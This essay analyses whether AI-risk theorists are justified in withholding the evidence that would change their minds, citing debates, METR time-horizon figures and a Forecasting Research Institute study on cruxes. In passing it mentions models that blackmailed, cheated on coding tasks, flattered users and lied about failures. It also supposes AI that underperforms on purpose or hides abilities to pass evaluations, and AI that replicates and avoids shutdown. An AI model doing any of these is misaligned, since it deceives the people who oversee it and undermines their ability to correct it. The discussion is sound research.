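# Information hazards and test-gaming as reasons to withhold AI safety cruxes

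## What it means to withhold a crux, and the two reasons for doing so

Some researchers predict that AI systems much more capable than people will be dangerous, and a few expect such systems to kill everyone. The best-known holder of the more extreme view is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Critics often ask these theorists what observation in the next few years would change their view. Some answer, but others decline and can give two reasons. Naming the observation might point developers (the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models) to a dangerous capability, or developers might optimize to produce the observation, which would then mean very little.

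Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue the critic's side somewhat heatedly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They ask for predictions about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see the superintelligence itself. They also object to evidence that people interpret only after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed, cheated on coding tasks and flattered their users to excess as signs of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues see human drives in the same cases. Because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what an alien drive would look like, each could interpret the cases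 as support for its own view.

### The terms

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question. In a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm give the example of someone who believes it is raining because they can see and feel the water. That person would drop the belief on learning that they were dreaming. What counts as a substantial change is a matter of degree, and most beliefs rest on several cruxes at once, so a theorist who names one has not promised to give up the whole position if the answer goes against it.

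Near-term evidence is something observable within a few years, before the AI systems in dispute exist. An experiment next year on whether models behave worse when they believe nobody is checking would count, but an AI takeover would not. The critic who asks about the next few years wants a crux that such evidence can settle, but many cruxes have none. For example, Barnett and colleagues think the book relies on a bad analogy between natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Whether that analogy holds could be a crux for both sides, but they would have to settle it mostly by argument.

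*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gives the standard definition of an information hazard, which is any risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one example, but the definition also covers blackmail material and film spoilers. In AI safety, the term usually means the narrower risk that spreading true information will speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, wrote an internal policy on this kind of information, and its plainest example is leaked code that trains networks faster.

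The short form "infohazard" has caused confusion because people have used it both for information that harms whoever hears it and for information that harms others if it spreads. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* proposes keeping the word for the first kind, of which the ending of a half-read novel is the classic example, and calling the second kind "exfohazards". The DNA sequence of smallpox is an exfohazard because it doesn't harm the reader, but everyone is worse off if it is easy to find. A withheld crux also belongs to the second kind. Hearing it doesn't harm the critic and might even help them, so only the danger to others can justify withholding it.

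Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people chose it to measure once they optimize for it. If a school's funding depends on exam results, its teachers can drill pupils on past papers, and marks will rise faster than understanding. Test-gaming is the behavior behind this effect, in which someone improves the result on a known test more than the property the test stands for. It need not involve cheating, since the teachers in the example break no rule and may sincerely believe that they are teaching.

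### The hazard argument

Written out with its premises, the case for silence on grounds of information hazard is this:

1. The crux reveals a path. An honest answer names a way to build more capable AI, or lets a competent reader work one out.
2. Someone who learns of the answer would act on it.
3. That person would not soon have found the path anyway.

If all three premises hold, answering brings dangerous AI closer. The argument needs all of them, so the doubts compound. A theorist who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of harm at one in eight. That may still be enough to justify withholding the answer if the harm is extinction.

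An answer can reveal a path even without details. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea is harmful even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that a bomb is possible also helps. A theorist's crux will seldom contain data, but it could easily contain an idea, as in "I would expect general AI within two years if somebody got this technique to work".

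The critic who asks is usually in no position to build anything, so whether someone would act on the answer depends on how far it spreads. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. One trusted critic is much more likely to keep a secret than a group of 30 colleagues, but a critic who finds the theorist's whole picture of AI absurd will see no danger in the crux either, and may publish a rebuttal that repeats it. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* asks listeners to keep such information to themselves even when they disagree, unless they already knew it or later reach it through their own research. A theorist who doubts that critics will follow this rule has a reason to withhold the crux even in private.

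The remaining premise, that developers would not soon have found the path anyway, is hard to define precisely. A path can be in the open literature and still count as unfound if nobody with the means to follow it takes it seriously. Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, is the risk created by pointing at something already public, which saves developers the work of singling it out from countless other directions. Conjecture accordingly tells its staff not to reveal even the company's interest in a published technique for faster training. The premise also depends on what counts as soon. One commenter on *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* suggests that a listener who would have had the idea a week later need only keep it secret for that week. By that reasoning, the harm of naming a crux is the time it saves developers, and an idea that several laboratories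 would reach next month is hardly worth hiding.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that answering would do some harm. Silence is justified only if that harm exceeds the benefit, which could be large: a good answer might persuade a government to act, or show the theorist to be wrong. Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms of information and deliberately leaves it to others to weigh them against the benefits. It also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and look harder for it. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban the dull memoir *Spycatcher* similarly made it a bestseller. A theorist who refuses to answer, citing an information hazard, therefore tells developers that there may be something to find, though not where to look.

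The argument also depends on the theorist being right about what current AI systems lack. A mistaken theory gives developers a false lead, so hiding it protects nobody. In a late 2021 debate with Ngo about AI capabilities, Yudkowsky acknowledged that this puts the theorist in an awkward position, because only a true theory can support a sound argument, but stating one does the world a disservice.

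### The gaming argument

The other case for silence has nothing to do with dangerous knowledge:

1. Developers want to pass the test that the theorist names.
2. Once they know the test, they can train their models for it.
3. A model can pass without having the property that the test stands for.

A theorist can make evidence less useful by naming it in advance. Suppose a theorist says, "I would worry less if models stopped lying about tasks they had failed", and describes the tasks. A developer then trains a model on thousands of similar tasks until the lies disappear. The model may now be honest, or it may have learned which tasks people check. It would pass the test in either case, so the theorist can't tell which happened. A pass on a test the developer had never heard of would have been some evidence of honesty.

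A developer would mostly not care about one theorist's test until a regulator, a large customer or the press adopted it, because then passing would be worth money. But a developer can also optimize for a published test without wanting to fool anybody, by trying several training methods and keeping whichever scores best on it.

Whether a model can pass without having the property is the premise that varies most from test to test. Someone who doubts that a program plays good chess can safely announce that a match win over the world champion would settle the question, because no amount of preparation would produce the win without the skill. If a safety test were like that, the theorist should publish it and hope that every developer trained for it. Theorists would want to hide the tests in which good behaviour and a good imitation of it look the same from outside. Even then, publishing a test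 may only partly undermine it, and economists have formal models of when announcing a test helps and when it hurts.

The two arguments also differ in the harm done by wrongly deciding to speak. If the hazard argument is sound, answering makes the world more dangerous, whether or not the critic is convinced. The harm is smaller if only the gaming argument is sound, because the theorist loses one good test and there may be others. A theorist who refuses to answer because of gaming therefore also has to argue that good tests are scarce enough to be worth keeping secret.

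People also decline for reasons unrelated to either argument. Some do not know what would change their mind, and others expect no decisive evidence before it is too late to use it.

### Three kinds of question

A critic who asks "What would change your mind?" may want to know what would reassure the theorist, alarm the theorist more, or change the theorist's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The two arguments for withholding the answer apply more strongly to some of these questions than to others.

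The risk of gaming is greatest when a crux describes what would reassure someone, because developers would like to display whatever counts as a good sign. The information hazard argument is much weaker here, since a description of trustworthy behaviour doesn't explain how to make AI more capable. There are exceptions. Conjecture assumes that safety research will turn up ways to make AI more capable, so a theorist who says "I would relax if you could read a model's goals by this method" may have revealed something that helps developers build more capable AI, as well as a standard of proof.

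When the crux is a warning sign, the incentive reverses, because developers want the sign not to appear. If they know that people would be frightened by a model that underperforms on purpose to hide what it can do, they can train away the visible symptom, and its absence then proves little. If the symptom appears anyway, it is still evidence of a problem, and arguably stronger evidence, because it appeared despite their efforts. Gaming is therefore a partial reason to withhold a warning sign, since it weakens only the evidence from the sign's absence. Withholding it also has a drawback, because people are less likely to look for a warning sign that nobody has named. The information hazard argument applies when the alarming thing is an ability. Someone who says "I would be frightened by a model that could learn a new trade in a week" sets a target that some developers would be glad to hit.

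A theorist who says what evidence would worry them more also reveals what would worry them less, because their current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later estimates. Suppose a theorist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, expects a warning sign with 90% probability, and would move to 82% on seeing it. If the sign doesn't appear, they must drop to 62%, since 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 62 = 80. The absence of a strongly expected sign therefore changes their estimate far more than its appearance would. A developer who suppressed the sign could cause an unwarranted 18-point drop in the theorist's estimate.

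The hazard argument is strongest for questions about timing. A theorist who says that progress will stall until models acquire a certain kind of memory has told developers what to work on. Gaming matters less here because developers want the real capability and gain little from faking it, although a forecaster who relies on a famous benchmark can still be misled by scores that developers have inflated for publicity. The hazard argument applies only to observations that would bring the forecast date forward, and only to those that name a missing ingredient. A theorist with a secret theory of intelligence could say "I would push my forecast back ten years if the next two generations of models got no better at long tasks" as safely as anyone else, because it doesn't tell developers how to make progress.

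## Recorded refusals and recorded answers

Yudkowsky made the clearest refusal on record in late 2021, during a long typed debate with Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance. They disagreed about why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees, whose brains are broadly similar. The answer might show how suddenly AI could become powerful. Yudkowsky had a model of the difference but thought explaining it would be a mistake, so Ngo asked how he suggested they continue.

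Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the theory without stating it. He said he had specific ideas about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) other than by making existing networks bigger. These ideas made him distrust forecasts that use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI will need. He thought Ngo could distrust such forecasts too without hearing the ideas, because almost any real detail about how the first AGI works would spoil the comparison with the brain. He drew an analogy to energy use. Anyone who knows how people and computers use energy can see that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other uses.

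Ngo replied that details had had the opposite effect on him. He had once been fairly persuaded by the argument that humans took off very fast by evolutionary standards and that AI would do the same. After looking into it, he concluded that the fast human takeoff was partly due to a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky countered that AI can run on more and more hardware while brains can't, but admitted that he didn't know how to turn this detail into a general argument. Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that Ngo wanted Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or back down. Yudkowsky said he was only looking for a way past the dilemma that stating a true theory of AGI capabilities is "a disservice to Earth", while a false one can't support a sound argument.

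That is the hazard argument, and he did not mention gaming. The dilemma leaves out theories that are right about one thing and vague about another. Someone could be right that progress will come suddenly but have only a vague idea of how to build the machine. Stating that theory would support a sound argument with little risk. Yudkowsky seems to have allowed for this in practice. Later in the conversation, Ngo asked him whether he would be comfortable saying publicly what mental steps inventing nanotechnology would require. He named several, including discarding the generalizations behind one's earlier answers and finding new ways to represent a question. He hoped that these were "sufficiently useless to AI developers that it is safe to give them".

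### What Yudkowsky did answer

Yudkowsky withheld a mechanism but answered most of Ngo's questions about evidence. He granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But this evidence did not convince Yudkowsky that a much larger model of the same kind would match a human.

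Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind?" he answered, adding that on his model of the future he was not supposed to know such things, except in rare cases when they were predictable. This admission is more useful than the refusal to a critic who calls the theory unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky may have been withholding a good prediction when he refused, but here he says he had none.

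He did say that he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write sound and correct science papers, and a little less sure that a GPT-5 that was merely a larger GPT-3 would not. He would be surprised if people got such papers from what he called shallow methods within five years, but he could not rule it out.

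These forecasts could have proved wrong, but they were poor tests of Yudkowsky's main claim. If an AI started doing real science, he said, the likely explanation was that training had taken it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". So he might have taken good papers by an AI as a sign of danger, while Ngo would have taken them as a sign that useful AI can stay narrow. Bad papers that passed peer review would not have tested the claim either, because Yudkowsky thinks that much published science is rearranged jargon and would not have been surprised if a narrow AI could produce it. Ngo found this position reasonable but remarked that it made it hard to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

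Ngo and Yudkowsky did try to design a test. Ngo proposed having people at the 10th percentile of intelligence study an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers about inflation and prices with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He said a fair comparison would have people read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then write their own, but he doubted that either version addressed the core of the dispute. They failed to find a test because their theories made the same predictions about most of what anyone could measure in 2021, not because anyone in this part of the conversation was protecting a secret.

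### An expected refusal

In another online exchange, a forum user who put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 95% proposed a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who thinks AGI will probably take much longer. Benson-Tilsen, evidently the author of the reply, was willing but wrote that a debate would not have much point if the other side's whole contribution was "I know how to do it! Also I won't tell you!"

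The forum user had not said this, so the exchange records an expected refusal, not an actual one. The expectation did have some basis. In an essay on timelines, Benson-Tilsen had replied to people who think they see how to build AGI. He wrote that in his "limited / filtered" experience, ideas known to be sufficient are neither widespread nor obvious. People who believe they have a working design and take the hazard argument seriously are the least likely to show it to him, so he may have seen mostly ideas that their owners did not think worth hiding.

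### People who answered

Benson-Tilsen states his own doubts in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski. He argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have few of them so far. He isn't persuaded by current models' success at more and more tasks, because he thinks they do badly at anything truly new.

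When readers of Benson-Tilsen's essay asked what would change his mind, he found the question frustrating but answered it. One reader asked what a language model could do within three years that would substantially shorten his timelines, and suggested solving a mathematical problem by inventing a useful definition. Benson-Tilsen replied that a short script could print a long list of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be new and useful. He said he would change his mind if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as quickly, in a field that needed them.

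He also sketched an experiment in which researchers would remove every trace of angular momentum from a model's training data, give the model some examples, and see whether it could reason about the idea. When another reader took this up, Benson-Tilsen withdrew it as underspecified, because he had not decided whether the researchers should also remove the cross product. Textbooks now use that operation to define angular momentum, but physicists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone explicitly developed it.

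Benson-Tilsen also answered that he would be very surprised if a model matched current ones on language after training on a thousandth of the human text. But he could already see how someone might technically meet that standard, by training a small model on the internal activations of a large one and then claiming to have used hardly any data. He would dismiss the result, and critics would accuse him of moving the goalposts. This is close to the gaming argument, but he uses it to explain why the question annoys him, not as a reason to keep quiet.

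Benson-Tilsen's answer led one commenter to propose a different test: whether a system could do very well at olympiad mathematics after learning from no human text. Benson-Tilsen said he was inclined to make it his standard example. He still thought the general demand for precise tests was unreasonable. People judge a defendant's intent, or whether an idea is interesting, without criteria exact enough to bet on, and he thought he should likewise be able to say without them that current AI doesn't understand things.

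Thane Ruthenis, an alignment writer who believes that current AI systems reveal almost nothing about how AGI will behave, gave a more elaborate test. An AI writing analytical software runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognizes the problem, works out several layers of new theory, checks the theory by experiment, and delivers software about as good as a human programmer's. Ruthenis worried about "reality Goodharting" on this test, meaning that a model might pass it in one odd field and nowhere else. So he added that AI would have to do such things routinely across most fields.

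The critic who had asked for the test objected that very few living people could pass it unaided, and that the extra condition would delay any change of mind, since small, private successes normally come before large, public ones. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high and was unhappy about it, but he thought the subject didn't allow a lower one. He was also tired of arguing about what would count as evidence, which felt to him like "too-meta fake work" compared with going out to find some.

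Around the start of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI soon, asked Ruthenis for a feat that would change his mind if an AI achieved it that year. Ruthenis answered that it would have to invent a new field of science, because anything less was too easy to fake. Kokotajlo replied that by the time anyone observed that, there would probably be little time left to act on it. So Ruthenis came up with something more modest, an AI for which three things hold:

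- The difficulty of the research problems it can solve keeps rising, more or less without limit, as it gets more time to think.
- Longer thinking helps it much more than running many copies side by side.
- The amount of human supervision it needs hardly grows.

He included the condition about copies because OpenAI's o3 model might otherwise have already passed by generating thousands of attempts and returning the most common answer.

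In that conversation, Kokotajlo asked Ruthenis what stopped language models from reasoning as people do. Ruthenis offered a loose guess about their training and architecture, then wrote that he "would rather not get into the specifics", and gave no reason. Like Yudkowsky, he was willing to describe what he would need to see but not the mechanism behind his view.

Another person who expects a sharp threshold between AGI and everything before it faced a similar question about what would show the threshold theory to be wrong. They proposed testing a model on a new board game about as complex as chess. If the model learned the game from written rules as well as an average person does, and no explosion in its abilities followed, the theory would be in doubt. But they could not say how different the game must be from known games, so they had little confidence in the test. They mostly expected overwhelming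 evidence to settle the matter before they saw a convincing test of this kind.

Demski, who gives roughly even odds of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029, named evidence that had already changed his mind. He used to think the amount of data language models need was a sign of a deep limitation. Then he read about the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a child hears, in which entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He also admits that his estimate depends on whom he has been talking to, running to decades after Benson-Tilsen and single-digit years after Kokotajlo.

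### The 8-to-16-hour crux

The easiest answer to check came in 2025 from a commenter beneath the dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and Demski. The commenter doubted that AGI was near but promised to put at least 75% on short timelines if AI began to show competent agentic behaviour, carrying out long tasks on its own. Another participant asked for a more definite test and suggested messy software jobs that would take a skilled person a week, including asking whoever set the job to clear up ambiguities. The commenter agreed and set the threshold at time horizons of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software engineering tasks. They had already offered to bet on this with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo helped to write, but the team had not taken the bet.

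A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organization METR publishes the best-known estimates, the longest of which was about an hour in March 2025. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a horizon of 8 hours by then would have been a sign of the very fast progress he had thought possible. Horizons had not reached 8 hours, and he revised his timelines. So two people with different expectations had publicly picked the same number, and it could prove either of them wrong.

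Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

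Measurement error leaves some doubt about whether models had reached 8 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The rate of growth barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours, and the low end is below the commenter's band. The rise from 5 hours to 12 was still a move to harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that tasks get steadily harder as they lengthen beyond half an hour.

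#### Were the tasks realistic?

The commenter's condition was about realistic tasks, and the evidence fits that much less closely. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its tasks were all self-contained and that none involved going back and forth with a human, whereas the week-long job in the comment thread did. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued gains on tasks with checkable answers and weaker results on tasks where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

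How much this matters depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at software tasks lasting years or even decades, provided that the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast task length was closer to hours or days. The commenter did not say which reliability they had in mind, but they accepted a description of an AI that "often" succeeds, which a model with a 50% success rate arguably does.

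Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the published horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. He finds that, at 80% reliability, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google sees. The comparison is rough because the METR-scale figures are extrapolated from other benchmarks and much of the internal work is research, which is messier than the software engineering the commenter asked about. Still, if the gap were even a third of that size, a nominal 12-hour horizon would be about one hour in practice, well below the threshold.

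#### Did anyone game the number?

Test-gaming can happen without intent. It is hard to believe that any developer trained a model to satisfy one person in a comment thread, but developers do train models heavily on coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and reward the right ones. METR's headline figure also comes from checkable tasks, so this training could lengthen the measured horizon faster than it improves the general competence that the commenter cared about. The weak results on judgment tasks fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that judgment is harder to learn and is improving more slowly, so they don't show that anyone gamed the figure.

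The exchange took place before any model had reached 8 hours, so it can't show whether the commenter kept the promise. If 8 hours was enough, METR's central estimate means that the commenter should now put at least 75% on short timelines. They could keep their earlier estimate if they meant 16 hours, or if they read "realistic" strictly, and the evidence on messy work would give them a reasonable case. Vague wording has weakened this crux more than publicity has. Stating in 2025 which tasks counted, and at what reliability, would have had no downside for the commenter and would have settled most of the argument.

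The team on the other side of the proposed bet did report a change in its forecasts. Asked in 2025 whether the early METR figures had altered his forecast, Kokotajlo said he would wait until the summer, when it would be clear whether the trend was accelerating. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an AI that can take over coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their forecasts rest on a published model but are still hard to test. METR notes that the model is highly sensitive to exactly how the growth of time horizons will speed up, and there is little data about that.

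### A small count

In six of these exchanges, someone directly asks for a test, an indicator or a prediction: Ngo's conversation with Yudkowsky, the questions to Benson-Tilsen about his essay, the two exchanges with Ruthenis, the one about the board game, and the one that produced the 8-to-16-hour crux. The sample is hand-picked, and Ruthenis appears in it twice.

All six people named at least one observation or forecast. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Ruthenis, also declined to explain a mechanism. Yudkowsky cited an information hazard, the danger of informing developers, and Ruthenis gave no reason. Nobody cited test-gaming as a reason for silence.

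These numbers can't show that refusals are rare. People who answer leave long threads that are easy to find, while people who prefer to say nothing mostly leave no record. A nondisclosure policy like the one MIRI adopted would also keep some of them out of such threads. Even in a random sample of six, finding no refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 40% at the 95% confidence level. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more people the question, and more systematically.

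Developers also cite information hazards. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed outside evaluators internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is close to Yudkowsky's reason, but Anthropic, unlike a theorist at a nonprofit, also has a commercial interest in keeping its rivals slow. METR could at least say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. Ngo had no comparable information about what Yudkowsky left out.

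Test-gaming is documented as a reason for withholding mainly among people who run tests and keep the questions from developers. No alignment theorist appears to have publicly given it as a personal reason for refusing to name a crux. Theorists do worry, in at least four of the six exchanges, that a model could pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This worry led them to ask for more demanding evidence, such as a new field of science or routine success across most fields. That can frustrate a critic who wants near-term evidence nearly as much as silence would, because an AI that met those demands might already be the kind of system in dispute.

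## Studies that asked people for their cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to look for cruxes over eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes what they found, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a journal version.

The project grew out of a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which suggested that near-term evidence might not settle their disagreement.

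For the new study, the institute chose 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". The concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast started at 25% and the skeptics' at 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned participants had worked a median of 31 hours and the skeptics 80.

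Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each summarized the other's view before they proposed cruxes together. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Each question described an event, and participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

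### How the study scored a crux

People often use "crux" for anything that would greatly change someone's mind, even if it is very unlikely to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags or green flags. They score a crux by how much learning its answer would change a forecast on average, so both the size of the change and its probability matter.

In one example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the participant will lower the risk estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of these two estimates equals the original forecast, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

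The score for moving from an old forecast q to a new forecast p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-10 logarithms, the drop to 6.2% scores 0.054 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. If the participant could learn for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe, the score would be 0.244, so this crux scores about 5% as much as certainty would.

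Few cruxes in the study did better. Each person's single best question scored a median of 5.3% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. Nobody had scored AI questions this way before, so there is no benchmark for whether 5% is poor. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because events before 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100. The skeptics' low starting forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, since that alone would make their present forecast higher than 0.1%.

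### What the participants named

The table shows some of the events that would most change the concerned group's forecasts, and the one that most narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. All figures are medians. Each column's median can come from a different person, so the rows don't average back to exactly 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to the concerned group | Their risk forecast if it happens | Their risk forecast if it doesn't | Skeptics' risk forecast if it happens |
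|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 0.1% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, and researchers can explain why | 10% | 8% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% |

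These answers don't fit well with Barnett and colleagues' charge that the case for AI doom is unfalsifiable. The concerned participants named three developments, all possible within seven years, that would cut their forecasts by about two thirds or more. But the two strongest depend on experts' opinions. For one, a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether alignment had a theoretical solution. The other depends on the views of five alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Richard Ngo, who both took part in the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. If a participant's crux is whether Soares becomes less worried, a critic still has to find out what would make him less worried. A leading theorist's silence therefore does more harm than it appears to, because other people's forecasts also depend on that theorist's cruxes.

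The skeptics' best question was, similarly, whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to their peers. They think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of strong new evidence. This trust was limited in both groups. The median skeptic would not move if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, so that question would probably push the groups further apart.

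The question about violence is closer to what a critic wants, and its wording guards against test-gaming. The model would have to withstand deliberate attempts to trick it, and researchers would need sound theoretical reasons to expect it never to fail, so training it to pass familiar tests would not be enough. Several concerned participants had little interest in violent text itself. They said that meeting the theoretical requirement would reassure them because it would mean that people had come to understand language models much better.

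The median participant in each group would not change their forecast in response to several popular indicators, such as US economic growth averaging 4% or more until 2030, or AI writing five published review articles and five of the most popular apps. Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts about economic output and scientific papers were poor tests of his main claim for much the same reason.

### The evaluator crux

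The best shared crux was whether METR (then ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, this question would reduce disagreement the most for 49. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

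Even so, it would not reduce disagreement by much. The study's main example is a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

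Weighing these outcomes requires a single probability for the finding. Blake gave it 15% and Yael 31.5%, and the organizers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage is correct for the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, but the organizers applied it to the gap in percentage points, which is only approximate. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the best shared crux would reduce a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

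Even that one point depends on how the organizers combined the probabilities. Yael puts the chance of the alarming finding at 31.5%. Weighted by that estimate, the two possible later forecasts average back to 22.9%, so Yael doesn't expect to move towards Blake at all. The gap shrinks only because the organizers' combined figure for the finding is lower, at 22.2%. Using that figure amounts to assuming that Yael is partly wrong about the crux and will find out by 2030.

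The two sides would therefore move closer together mainly if evaluators did not find the abilities. Nobody can be sure of that result before the deadline, although a positive finding could come at any time. Test-gaming would produce the same result, as would an AI that hid what it could do.

#### Doubts about the test

One concerned participant, alias Ume, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% but would lower it to 3% if evaluators reported all three abilities. Ume argued that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would probably also be clever enough to hide them, so an AI that showed them would probably be on our side. Ume gave such a report only a 6% chance, partly because testing such a powerful system in an open enough environment would be reckless.

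The same finding would make eight of the 11 people in the concerned group more worried and three, including Ume, less worried. Some expected good evaluations to prompt governments to act, while others mainly saw a sign that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. A critic couldn't use the result to test the case for AI risk, because people who make that case disagree about what the result would mean.

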